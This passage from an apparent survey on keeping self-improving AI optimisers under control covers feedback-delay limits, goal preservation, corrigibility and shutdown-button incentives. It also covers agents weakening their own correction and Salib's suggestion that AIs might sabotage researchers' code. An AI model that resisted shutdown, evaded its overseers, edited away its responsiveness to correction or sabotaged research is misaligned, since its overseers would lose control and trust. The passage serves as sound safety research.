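x(t+1) = x(t) − K·x(t − delay) + d(t)

The error after t updates is x(t). The gain, K, is how strongly the regulator responds to an error, and d is the disturbance from the next update. The delay is the number of updates between an error and the regulator's response to it. In a self-improving optimiser, x could be the gap between the proxy score and an independent check, and d the amount by which the next accepted update would widen that gap.

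With no delay and no further disturbance, each update multiplies the error by 1 − K, where K is the gain. A gain of 0.5 halves the error each time, and so does a gain of 1.5, though it overshoots and reverses the error's sign. At a gain of 2 the error changes sign with each update without shrinking, and above 2 it grows.

Delay makes moderate gains unsafe because the governor keeps correcting errors that are already gone. The table shows what happens to a single initial error of 1 under a gain of 1.

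| Update | No delay | Delay of one update | Delay of two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | −1 | 4 |

If there is no delay, one correction removes the error. With a delay of one update, the error oscillates for ever at the same size. With a delay of two, the error reaches zero at update 3, but the corrections for the errors at updates 1 and 2 have yet to take effect. They then push the error to −2, and each later swing is larger.

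The exact limit on the gain is known. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*, credits it to earlier work by Levin and May and by Kuruklis. For a delay of k updates, the error dies out only if

0 < K < 2 cos(kπ / (2k + 1))

This gives a limit of 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one update, about 0.618 with two and about 0.445 with three. A designer would want to stay well below these values, because a loop just inside the limit settles slowly.

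The same equation arises in training neural networks. Engineers can divide a large network into stages that run simultaneously on different processors, but each correction may then rely on weights from several updates earlier. In *PipeMare*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) showed that when the delay is long, the largest safe step is roughly inversely proportional to it. At a delay of ten updates, the limit on the gain is about 0.15, and in their simulation with a gain of 0.2 the error grew without bound. They found the same inverse relation in a regression problem with 12 dimensions, which suggests that the result is useful beyond a single error variable.

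Another training method, GPipe, avoids the delay by making the stages wait for one another, which leaves some processors idle. With 8 stages and 4 portions of data per update, the processors work only 4/11 (36%) of the time. Designers of a self-improving optimiser face a similar choice between waiting for a check and going ahead before its result arrives.

### Faster updates and a check of fixed length

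If a check takes a fixed amount of clock time, speeding up the loop lengthens the delay, measured in updates. If an independent check takes one day, the delay is one update for a system that updates once a day and a hundred updates for a system that updates a hundred times a day. Human review, for example, does not speed up with the system.

The effect on the error depends on the disturbance. If d is constant, the error stops changing when the correction K·x equals d, which leaves an error of d/K, as in Maxwell's moderator. Delay does not change this formula as long as the loop is stable, but it reduces the gain a designer can safely use. The last column below assumes a gain of half the limit.

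| Updates a day | Delay in updates | Limit on the gain | Lasting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2d |
| 10 | 10 | 0.149 | 13d |
| 100 | 100 | 0.0156 | 128d |

The lasting error rises from 2d to 128d only because every update still adds the full disturbance, d. If the faster system makes a hundred updates that each add a hundredth as much, the lasting error is about 1.3d, compared with 2d in the slow system. Faster updating is dangerous in this model when the updates do not shrink in proportion, as would be the case in a system that increased both the number and the reach of its changes.

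### Disturbances that grow

The disturbance could also grow as the system gets better at changing itself. Suppose d grows by a factor g at every update. With no delay, the error settles to

x(t) = d(t) / (g − 1 + K)

To see why, suppose the error is always c times the current disturbance. At the next update the disturbance is g times larger, so the error must be c·g·d(t). Under the model, the error at that update is also (1 − K)·c·d(t) + d(t). Equating the two gives c = 1/(g − 1 + K). Since c is constant, the error grows at the same rate as the disturbance.

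A higher gain lowers the multiple but leaves the growth rate unchanged. Suppose the disturbance starts at 1 and grows by 10% an update, and the designers can tolerate an error of 100. With a gain of 0.5, the error passes 100 at update 43. Doubling the gain to 1 delays this by seven updates, to update 50. Even a gain just below the limit of 2 would delay it only to update 57.

Delay makes the correction much less effective. With a delay of ten updates and a gain of 0.075, half the limit, the error settles at about 7.8 times the current disturbance, compared with 10 times without a regulator. The reduction is small because the regulator responds to the error from ten updates ago, which was only 39% as large as the present one.

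Drift need not grow by a constant factor. Improvements may become harder to find, and if the loop slows down, the disturbance would be smaller than this model predicts. The calculation shows only that a regulator that works well against steady drift can fail against accelerating drift, even if nobody tampers with it.

### The internal model principle

A better regulator would anticipate the growth. *The internal model principle of control theory* (Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham, 1976) sets out what such a regulator must contain in linear systems where the disturbance follows a known type of pattern. To drive the error to zero, and still do so when the machine's properties change slightly, the regulator must use feedback from the error and include a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

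Maxwell's governor meets this requirement for a constant disturbance. Once the error is gone, its moving piece stays where it is and keeps supplying the constant correction that offsets a constant load. Watt's device can't do this, because its correction disappears when the error does.

The model without delay can illustrate the principle. Suppose the regulator removes the whole of the current error at each update. It also works out the last disturbance from the change in the error and subtracts a prediction of the next one in advance. With a disturbance that grows by 10% an update, the result depends on the prediction:

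| Predicted next disturbance | Error left, as a share of the newest disturbance |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| The same as the last | 9% |
| The last one plus 10% | 0% |

The second regulator assumes constant drift. It cuts the error to an eleventh of its former size, but the remaining error still grows by 10% with each update. Only the third has the right model, which predicts 10% growth. If growth speeds up to 20% and the model doesn't change, the error returns at about 8% of the newest disturbance and grows by 20% with each update.

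A loop that revises its own improvement procedure could cause this sort of change. The regulator would then need to learn the new pattern from the errors it observes before they exceed the limit. The principle does not rule out a constraint on such a loop, because the designers may only need to keep the error below a certain level, and a simpler regulator can do this if the disturbance stays bounded. Designers can also reduce the disturbance directly by accepting fewer or smaller updates.

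### Requisite variety

Regulators also need enough different responses to cope with the disturbances they face. The psychiatrist and cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby expressed this in the 1950s as the law of requisite variety. "Variety" here means the number of distinguishable states, usually on a logarithmic scale. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, give the law in this form:

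variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of the regulator

Suppose a machine can undergo eight different disturbances and its regulator has two responses. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the disturbances have a variety of 3 and the regulator a variety of 1, so the outcomes have a variety of at least 2, which means at least four possible outcomes. The regulator would need eight responses to produce the same outcome every time.

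This calculation relies on the condition that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Short statements of the law often omit this. A thick wall violates the condition because it keeps out rain, wind and stray footballs without a separate response to each.

A gate that can only accept or reject updates can stop an unlimited variety of bad ones, because rejecting any update leaves the current version in place, but the gate must be able to tell which updates are bad. Twenty pass-or-fail tests can produce about a million patterns of results, yet if a harmful update and a harmless one produce the same pattern, the gate must treat them alike. Wang and colleagues use a result from communication theory to make a related point, that a regulator fails if it cannot receive corrective information as fast as the disturbances require, however good its rule for using that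 information.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, a position paper, argues for applying cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control and communication, to AI agents. It recommends two levels of regulation, an idea that also comes from Ashby. A fast inner loop keeps the system within an acceptable range, and a slow outer loop revises the range if the inner loop repeatedly fails. For a coding agent, the inner loop might restate the original specification and list the requirements that are still failing every 20 to 50 steps. If the same requirements fail at several checkpoints, the outer loop reformulates the goal or requests human input.

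This arrangement could help an agent on a long task. It is less reassuring for an agent that improves itself, because an outer loop that can redefine the acceptable range could widen it until a failing system counts as acceptable. Someone would still have to decide what the outer loop may change. Wang and colleagues recognise that self-improvement modifies the structures that keep an agent reliable and its goals stable. They regard separating the two levels as the answer in principle, but list preventing runaway drift under recursive self-improvement as a problem that is still open.

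### Does a good regulator need a model?

A theorem in Roger Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, seems to imply an even stronger requirement. Taken literally, the title suggests that a constraint on a self-improving optimiser must contain a model of the optimiser, which would become harder to provide as the optimiser became more complicated.

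The theorem itself is much narrower. It concerns a system that can be in various states, a regulator that chooses a response, and an outcome that depends on both. A regulator counts as good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, measured by entropy, and is no more complicated than necessary. Conant and Ashby prove that such a regulator gives the same response whenever the system is in the same state.

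The key step in the proof concerns a regulator that sometimes picks one response and sometimes another in the same state. If the two responses lead to different outcomes, the regulator can make the outcome more predictable by always picking the one that adds to the more common outcome. If they lead to the same outcome, switching between them adds unnecessary complexity. So the best simple regulator has a fixed rule that assigns a response to each state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a rule a model of the system.

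Critics object that this is a very weak sense of "model", because the rule can assign the same response to every state. A bolt that keeps a door closed in any wind satisfies the theorem, yet examining the bolt reveals nothing about the wind. The theorem also does not require the regulator to store information or predict what the system will do. Its test of quality does not measure whether the outcome is desirable, so a regulator that always stops the engine passes because it makes the speed perfectly predictable.

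The slogan is therefore poor evidence that a constraint has to be as sophisticated as the system it constrains. A computer with no network connection prevents every version of an agent from sending data over the network, and it needs no model of how the agent works. Keeping a proxy close to a true objective is harder and may well require detailed knowledge of the system, but the Conant–Ashby theorem does not prove that it does. The internal model principle is closer to the popular meaning of the slogan, because it requires the regulator to reproduce the pattern of the disturbance. However, this requirement has been proved only for a particular class of systems, and only when the error must go to zero.

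### Natural selection as a governor

The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace compared natural selection to a governor in 1858, in *On the Tendency of Varieties to Depart Indefinitely From the Original Type*, the essay he sent to Charles Darwin. He wanted to explain why a weakness in one part of an animal usually goes with a strength in another, as when an animal without defensive weapons can run fast. An animal with an uncompensated weakness would struggle to survive, and its kind would soon die out. He wrote that this principle works like the governor of a steam engine, which "checks and corrects any irregularities almost before they become evident".

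In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), the anthropologist Gregory Bateson credited Wallace with the first cybernetic model and concluded that natural selection acts mainly to keep a species unvarying. He later suggested that if Wallace rather than Darwin had started the trend in evolutionary thinking, the cybernetic movement might have come a century earlier.

In *Wallace's Unfinished Business* (2004), the librarian and Wallace scholar Charles H. Smith agreed that the comparison was important but objected that negative feedback alone cannot explain evolution, because a process that only returns a species to its former state produces nothing new. Smith drew on a 1963 paper by Magoroh Maruyama, which distinguished feedback that counters deviations from feedback that amplifies them. In Smith's theory, amplifying feedback operates when populations spread into new surroundings and form new ecological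 relationships.

Scholars also disagree about what Wallace meant. Smith (2021), in *Wallace on the Balance of Nature*, traces the passage to the naturalist Alexander von Humboldt, who believed that the conflicting forces of nature tend towards equilibrium. Smith says Wallace did not know the concepts of negative and positive feedback directly, although he recognised the essentials of negative feedback. Krakauer, in *The Evolution of Selection*, treats the governor more simply, as a mechanical metaphor that helped explain an unfamiliar idea to Victorian scientists.

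The rest of Wallace's essay is hard to reconcile with Bateson's emphasis. Its title refers to varieties departing indefinitely from the original type, and Wallace concludes that there is "no reason to assign any definite limits" to this progression. In a passage from 1889 that Smith quotes, he says that selection preserves the existing balance while conditions stay the same and changes species when conditions change. In engineering terms, selection holds a species close to a setting, and the environment moves the setting.

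The comparison shows that, in a self-improving system, a gate that selects on a proxy score corrects departures from the proxy's requirements, not from the true objective, as in Moser and colleagues' example of the timed agent. A governing constraint needs to respond to the gap between the proxy and the true objective, or to some independent sign of that gap.

### Where the comparison with an engine breaks down

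A steam governor has several advantages that a constraint on a self-improving optimiser may lack. The first is that the factory owner wants a steady speed, and the governor's balls respond directly to speed. Even this measurement can go wrong. Maxwell pointed out that the normal speed of Jenkin's governor depended partly on friction between two surfaces whose condition could not be kept constant. But speed is far easier to measure than the security of software or the honesty of an answer.

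Adding a measurement error to the model shows why this matters. Suppose the regulator fails to detect an amount b of the true error and responds only to the rest. With a constant disturbance, the true error settles at

b + d/K

If b is 2 and d is 0.1, the error is 2.2 at a gain of 0.5 and 2.1 at a gain of 1. Doubling the gain halves the part of the error that comes from d, from 0.2 to 0.1, but doesn't change the part that comes from b. Only a better measurement can reduce b.

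In a steam engine, b might change as parts wear, but the engine does not search for ways to increase it. Factory machines start and stop for reasons unrelated to what the governor can detect. In a self-improving optimiser, b can grow as undetected faults pass the gate, and it may grow faster if the proposer learns which changes the gate accepts. Increasing the gain would then be the wrong remedy, because the regulator would respond more strongly to a measurement that had become less informative.

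The engine also cannot rebuild its governor. Suppose it could, and the owner kept whichever version did the most work in an hour. A version with a slightly weaker governor would run faster and do more work, so the owner would keep it. The next version might weaken the governor again. If each accepted update reduced the gain by 5%, the correction would eventually shrink almost to zero, and the error would grow by nearly the full disturbance at every update. SICA's overseer was editable, so this kind of change was possible, though there is no evidence that it happened.

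Placing the governor outside the editable part of the system would prevent updates from reducing the governor's gain, but the limits on gain and delay would still apply. If the results of an unchangeable check arrive a hundred updates late, too strong a response can still destabilise the system, while a response weak enough to be safe can leave a large error.

Some contributors to online discussions of AI safety argue that control must fail for a more fundamental reason. Any control system has a limited ability to sense, compute and act, so it can manage only some of a complex machine's effects on its surroundings, and that share shrinks as the machine gains components. Selection, in their view, works through all of the machine's effects, so any effect that helps a component persist or multiply tends to become more common, even if the control system cannot detect it. They conclude that evolutionary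 feedback must outrun control feedback, and that self-sustaining machines would eventually create conditions in which humans could not survive.

One critic replied that whether control succeeds depends on the particular system and world, and that it is easy to imagine simple worlds where it does. Another reader thought the argument asserted its conclusion more than proved it. Its defenders answered that the critics must first show that the selection forces are simple enough for the machinery to model and correct.

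That answer puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. The claim is that control is impossible in every case, so a single exception refutes it. One exception is a loop in which only one quantity matters, an accurate gate measures it, and no update can alter the gate. Selection can then operate for any number of updates without pushing that quantity past the limit. Comparing the number of possible effects with the controller's capacity is also misleading. Watt's governor does not need to detect which of a hundred factory machines has stopped, because all of them affect the speed of the same shaft.

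Systems that lack such a shared measurement do face a serious risk, because harmful effects that never influence anything the regulator measures can build up uncorrected. Whether selection outruns control in a particular system depends on how many harmful effects escape measurement, how fast they accumulate and how long correction takes to arrive. Engineers could try to estimate these quantities, but the general argument includes no values for them.

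## Whether a self-modifying agent keeps a constraint written into its goals

Selecting engines only for the work they do can weaken the governor, because nothing in the engine acts to preserve it. A designer might hope to avoid this in a self-improving optimiser by making the constraint one of its goals, which would give the optimiser a reason to reject any update that removed the constraint. Most theory on this question concerns idealised agents that choose their own modifications.

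### Goal preservation and its loophole

The agents considered here have a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, and they choose the action with the highest expected number. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all such agents will protect their utility functions from change. Suppose a chess-playing agent could change itself to value only collecting stamps. The new version would win fewer games. The present version makes the decision and scores outcomes by games won, so it rejects the change, even though the stamp collector would give its own future a high score.

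The argument that an agent will preserve its goals has exceptions. An agent that bargains with others who can partly see its goals may do better by changing those goals, for instance to make a promise credible or to stop blackmail from working.

The same argument gives an agent reason to improve itself, since a more capable version would usually achieve more of what the agent values now. In the later *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), Omohundro predicted that autonomous systems will eventually have reason to redesign themselves completely. A worried designer might therefore add a goal of avoiding self-modification. In *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), Omohundro imagined a system with "a kind of revulsion" to changing its own source code. He expected it to get the benefits of self-modification in another way. It might build a separate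 agent to do the improved computation, or add a layer of software on top of its code and change only that layer.

Suppose an agent's goals include an aversion to editing its own code. An improvement adds 5 to its score, editing its code subtracts 8, and building a separate program with the same improvement subtracts 1. Editing the code scores −3 and building the program scores 4, so the agent builds the program and keeps its aversion. An agent that preserves its goals keeps a constraint as the designers wrote it, including any gaps. A constraint on results, such as sending no data over the network by any means, leaves fewer gaps than a ban on one particular action, but many results are hard to define.

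### Three ways to value a changed future

Omohundro's argument assumes that the agent foresees what a change will do and judges the result by its present goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed how much depends on this assumption. At every step, the agent in their model acts on the world and also chooses the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. They compared three kinds of agent:

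- A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present function, but assumes that its present version will go on choosing the actions.
- A realistic agent scores the future with its present function and correctly predicts how the modified version will act.

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose proper play earns an average of 0.6 a step, while the modified agent, which no longer has reason to choose good moves, would earn 0.1. Suppose also that each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. A steady amount per step is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times that amount in total.

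| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent has reason to change its function because it counts the perfect scores the new one would award. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change because it expects to keep playing well afterward, so it could ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has reason to keep its current function.

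A realistic agent still accepts useful changes. A faster search routine that raised its average reward to 0.7 would be worth 7, so the agent would adopt it. Everitt and colleagues consider this an advantage over a utility function that punishes all self-modification, because that function would also block useful changes.

They prove that if a realistic agent's first version acts optimally, every later version will also act optimally by the original utility function. Suppose the first version picked a successor that would act worse after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation some probability, so even a rare lapse lowers the expected value of that choice. Keeping the present policy would have scored higher, which contradicts the assumption that the agent chose optimally. The same reasoning applies to each successor's choice.

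The theorem assumes that the agent knows which of its actions modify it and how. It also covers only changes to the agent itself. A realistic chess agent that values reported rewards could alter the chess program to report wins without changing its own utility function. Tan and colleagues' sealed evaluator addresses this kind of tampering.

Working improvement loops also differ from the model in who chooses which changes survive. The Darwin Gödel Machine selects parents by a fixed rule, regardless of its agents' goals, so a version that dropped a constraint and scored well could have many descendants. In such a loop, an agent's goals can influence what it proposes, but they do not control which proposals survive.

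### Agents that are only nearly rational

No real agent always finds the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents with one of four slight imperfections. An agent may choose slightly worse actions than the best available, or it may choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor, γ, which is how much each step counts relative to the one before.

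The ability to self-modify does not worsen the worst case for agents whose utilities, beliefs or discount factors are slightly wrong. They still choose the best action according to what they know, which is nearly right, so they avoid modifications that look harmful.

Imperfect choices are more dangerous. Suppose the agent's behaviour, valued from the first step, falls short of the best possible by at most ε. A loss of L from step t onwards is worth only γ^(t−1) × L when valued from the first step. The agent can therefore stay within its margin of error as long as

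L ≤ ε / γ^(t−1)

The limit on the loss grows exponentially until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the most value the agent could obtain. The table uses γ = 0.9, so the agent can lose at most 10. It also uses ε = 0.1, which is 1% of that maximum.

| Step | Largest possible loss from that step onwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.4 |
| 41 | 6.8 |
| 45 | 10 |

Errors can do this damage without building on one another. For example, a single early modification could ruin the agent completely at step 45. Discounted to the first step, the loss is just under 0.1, which is within the margin. Discounting gives the distant future so little weight that a nearly rational agent can sacrifice it. If the agent discounted less, with γ = 0.99 and an error still equal to 1% of the maximum, total ruin would not fall within the margin until step 460.

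If the designers cared about the future only as much as the agent does, they would lose almost nothing. Tětek and colleagues think designers are more likely to add discounting for practical reasons, such as making planning manageable, while still caring about the long run.

These are worst-case results. Tětek and colleagues constructed an agent that comes close to the limit but do not claim that most agents would. Their model also gives the agent unlimited freedom to modify itself and leaves out human correction. Checking that each new version remained within ε of the best would prevent the decline but would require a trusted measure of the best. An agent could also accept only changes that it can prove beneficial, but what it can prove is limited.

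The reassuring result about wrong utility functions limits the loss to 2ε/(1 − γ), but only if the error stays below ε in every situation the agent could reach. Proxies often fail to meet this condition. With γ = 0.9, an ε of 0.01 limits the loss to 0.2 out of a possible 10, but an ε of 0.5 raises the limit to 10, which gives no protection. A proxy subject to extremal Goodhart has a large ε, even if it is accurate in ordinary conditions.

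### When the preserved goal is wrong

Goal preservation doesn't help when the designers gave the agent the wrong goal. Suppose the chess agent's utility function counts every win, including those the agent gets by crashing its opponent's program. Crashing earns the agent 0.9 a step and fair play earns 0.6. The designers also value fair play at 0.6 a step, but they place no value on wins by crashing. When they notice the problem, they try to give the agent a new function that rewards only fair wins.

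| | Value by the agent's present function | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps its present function | 9 | 0 |
| The agent accepts the correction | 6 | 6 |

A realistic agent judges the correction by its present function, under which it would lose 3. It therefore has reason to prevent the correction if doing so would lose it less than 3. The theorem showing that a good goal is safe from careless self-modification applies equally to this mistaken proxy.

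Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They add that a realistic agent designed to learn its goals gradually may have reason to modify itself to stop learning, because further learning would change its present goals. It may also have reason to stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected score, even though exploration might reveal that its beliefs about the world are wrong.

### Preserving the willingness to be corrected

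A better goal would include accepting correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or shut it down. It must not deceive or manipulate them, and it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It must also preserve their ability to correct it when it modifies itself or creates other agents. Without this last property, an agent that accepts correction could produce a successor that does not.

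Penalties for resisting correction have the same weakness as Omohundro's aversion to self-modification. If the designers penalise deception, the agent still has reason to look for ways to mislead them that their definition of deception doesn't cover. Making the agent uncertain about its goals doesn't solve this either. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that must find out what gives people the most internal satisfaction. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still have reason to resist programmers who wanted to stop it drugging people.

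A small version of the problem involves an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent gets the ordinary utility of its work. If they do, it gets a reward for shutting down.

The size of this reward matters. Suppose the work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance the programmers will press the button. The agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but either change reduces the value of its work by 1 if the work continues.

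| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **6** | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | **15** | 10.1 | 18.9 |

With a reward of 2, the agent does best by preventing a button press, and with a reward of 20 it does best by causing one, perhaps by behaving badly enough to alarm the programmers. Of the three rewards, only 10 gives it reason to leave the button alone. But the value of the work changes as the agent acts and learns, so a fixed reward will not stay right for long.

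A technique called utility indifference automatically adjusts the agent's reward when the programmers press the shutdown button. The agent receives its utility for shutting down plus a correction that makes its expected total equal to what it would have expected without a press. It then has no reason to give up any utility to make a press more or less likely.

Arbital's reference article *Utility indifference* also requires that the agent want to preserve the switch and its behaviour even if it can modify itself. The version Soares and colleagues analysed fails this condition. Suppose the agent is writing control software for heavy machinery, and can either make the machines obey a stop command or save a little time by leaving the command out.

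| | Machines obey the stop command | Machines ignore the stop command |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses the button | 10 | 10.1 |
| Shutdown utility if somebody presses it | 5 | −1,000 |
| Correction | +5 | +1,010.1 |
| Total if somebody presses it | 10 | 10.1 |

The correction cancels even the utility lost in a disaster, so the agent gives up the stop command for a gain of 0.1. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain and however bad the disaster. Preserving the agent's goals perfectly would not help, because its utility function assigns no value to its successors' ability to shut down.

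The correction also gives the agent a perverse incentive to press its own button. Suppose the agent will get 10 if a coin lands on heads and nothing if it lands on tails, so it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands on tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, when the agent gets 10. The correction therefore gives it 10 after tails too.

Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. They considered the failure to preserve shutdown harder to fix, because it comes from the compensation that makes the agent indifferent. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong's version of the technique avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, so it may take bad gambles. Telling the agent to preserve shutdown above all else could lead it to use enormous resources repeatedly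 checking that it can still shut down. In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all their conditions, and suggested that a solution might require abandoning utility maximisation.

### Losing the ability to learn from correction

An agent can also become impossible to correct without having any reason to resist. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, build on work from 2025 that describes a "utility–learning tension", in which edits that raise an agent's utility can damage the conditions it needs for later learning. The damage can affect what the agent can represent, how strongly new evidence changes it, or which further edits it accepts.

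For instance, a coding agent might speed itself up by discarding distinctions that its tests never use. If it no longer distinguishes files it has permission to delete from files it is merely able to delete, it can't learn a general rule from a correction about permission, and may learn only to leave one particular file alone.

Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that receives both task rewards and human corrections, and edits itself so that corrections count for less. If each edit cut the weight on corrections by 20%, a correction would have about 11% of its original effect after ten edits. The agent might still be improving at its task, so users could easily miss the change.

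An agent that increases its own capacity can also become harder to correct. With enough capacity, it can memorise ten corrections as ten exceptions without changing its general behaviour. According to Wang and colleagues, learning is guaranteed to generalise, whatever kind of data the agent meets, only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of every model the agent could reach by editing itself. Without such a limit, corrections that were enough to teach one version could be too few to teach a later one.

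An ordinary gate would not detect any of this, because the ability to learn from later corrections adds nothing to the current score, just as slow correct answers added nothing in Moser and colleagues' example. If corrections tend to interrupt the task, an edit that weakens their effect could even raise the score.

Some related evidence suggests that this can happen without a motive. Neural networks trained for a long time on changing data can lose some of their ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Pu and colleagues note that further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviour. These findings make the tension plausible, but do not show that self-improving systems commonly edit away their ability to learn. Wang and colleagues support their account with a small synthetic study and do not claim to have validated it on deployed systems.

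One proposal is to set a minimum level of learnability and test how much a batch of corrections changes each new version of the agent. A gate could apply the corrections to a copy of the agent, test the copy on different cases, and reject the update if the copy's behaviour had changed too little. This would measure responsiveness to correction, which a task score does not, although an agent could keep responding to the test corrections while losing its response to others. Another proposal is to reserve some learning capacity for future corrections. The reserve would have to lie outside the part of the agent that it can edit, or a later update could use it for the task.

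### Would a capable agent decline to improve itself?

The legal scholar Peter Salib thinks goal preservation might stop many self-improvement loops before they start. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that the usual reasons for people to fear a more capable AI also apply to an AI considering whether to create or become one. He uses words such as "fear" and "want" as metaphors for how a goal-directed system would act.

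Salib's main example is an AI that developers trained to make paper clips. It earned its rewards by bending metal, so it may have come to value bending metal more than paper clips. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it happens in practice. In one experiment he describes, an AI learned to open chests in an environment where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it went on collecting keys it could not use.

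If the paper clip AI retrained itself, the new version might discover that casting metal earns more reward than bending it, and come to value casting. The new version would make more paper clips, but the original would count the change as a failure. Copying the original reward function would not prevent this, because that function produced the mismatch. The AI also could not easily copy its actual goals, which are spread across billions of parameters in a form nobody knows how to read.

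Salib then asks whether an AI would first learn to recognise the danger, to improve AI systems, or to align an improved system with its own goals. He expects it to acquire these abilities in that order, because each seems to require most of what the previous one does, and more. An AI able to improve itself would then already recognise the danger, and would wait until it had solved alignment. Salib predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability if the decision were left to AIs. If alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, an AI could improve itself without waiting, but people would probably have solved alignment by then too.

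The argument is weaker for improvements that don't change the agent's goals. Salib considers an AI that copies itself or moves to faster hardware. He argues that a copy that valued its own output would compete with the original, and that a much faster system might develop different priorities. His points apply less well to SICA's file-editing tool, which improved the agent without changing its language model. An agent that protects its goals might still adopt many such changes.

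An agent would also have to weigh the danger against the benefit. Suppose its present version will achieve 6, while an improved version will achieve 9 if its goals survive and 0 if they don't. The agent should improve itself if the chance of its goals surviving is above two-thirds. If people are about to replace it with a newer model, and it will achieve only 1 if it doesn't improve itself, a chance above one in nine is enough. Salib points out that people are likely to stop running obsolete models, and sees this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human progress. It could also be a reason for them to improve themselves quickly.

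Competition could have a similar effect, since an AI that held back might lose to one that didn't. Salib answers that AIs may cooperate better than people do, because there may be few of them and they might be able to inspect one another's code. He suggests they could also corrupt data or add bugs to researchers' code to stop people from building better systems. Such sabotage might slow AI progress, but it would be a serious failure of human control.

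The argument also applies only to agents that resemble Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent. A hedonistic agent would accept new goals that were easier to satisfy, and an ignorant one would not foresee the effects of changing its goals.

The most practical objection to Salib's argument is that people can run the self-improvement loop whatever the agent's goals are. Salib grants that humans may push capabilities forward themselves, and he excludes from his argument tool-like systems that have no model of their own goals. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, reluctant versions that proposed only weak changes would tend to have lower-scoring descendants, so the loop would select against the reluctance that Salib expects to slow self-improvement.

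## Whether an automatic gate can accept only real improvements

An agent's goals may not decide which changes survive, so a designer might put the constraint in the gate instead. If the gate accepted only updates that served the true objective, the system could not drift, however many updates it went through. The strictest test a gate could apply is mathematical proof, and the best-known design that requires proof is more than twenty years old.

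### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. One part of its initial software performs its task in an ordinary, imperfect way, and another searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function that accounts for both rewards and the computing resources used.

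The proof searcher generates possible rewrites together with attempted proofs. It can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so it cannot insert an invalid step. When it proves that making a rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code unchanged, the machine carries out the rewrite. A rewrite can replace all of the machine's code, including the proof searcher.

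The comparison is strict because a machine that keeps its current code also continues to search for better rewrites. Suppose the current code would earn 10 if it never changed, and a rewrite available now would earn 12. If further search would lead to an expected 13, after accounting for the resources the search uses, the machine cannot prove that the rewrite is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms, resources and initial search method.

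He accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too much time or memory. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, judged this kind of exhaustive search theoretically optimal but computationally infeasible. Proof also does not correct a bad utility function. If the designers wrote a flawed proxy into the axioms, the machine would prove that its rewrites raise that proxy.

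### The Löbian obstacle

Replacing the proof searcher raises a further problem, because the present version must show that its successor will make good decisions, and those decisions will rest on proofs not yet found. The reference article *Tiling Agents* describes an agent as "tiling" itself when it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. The problem is how the first agent can trust the later ones to keep to its objective.

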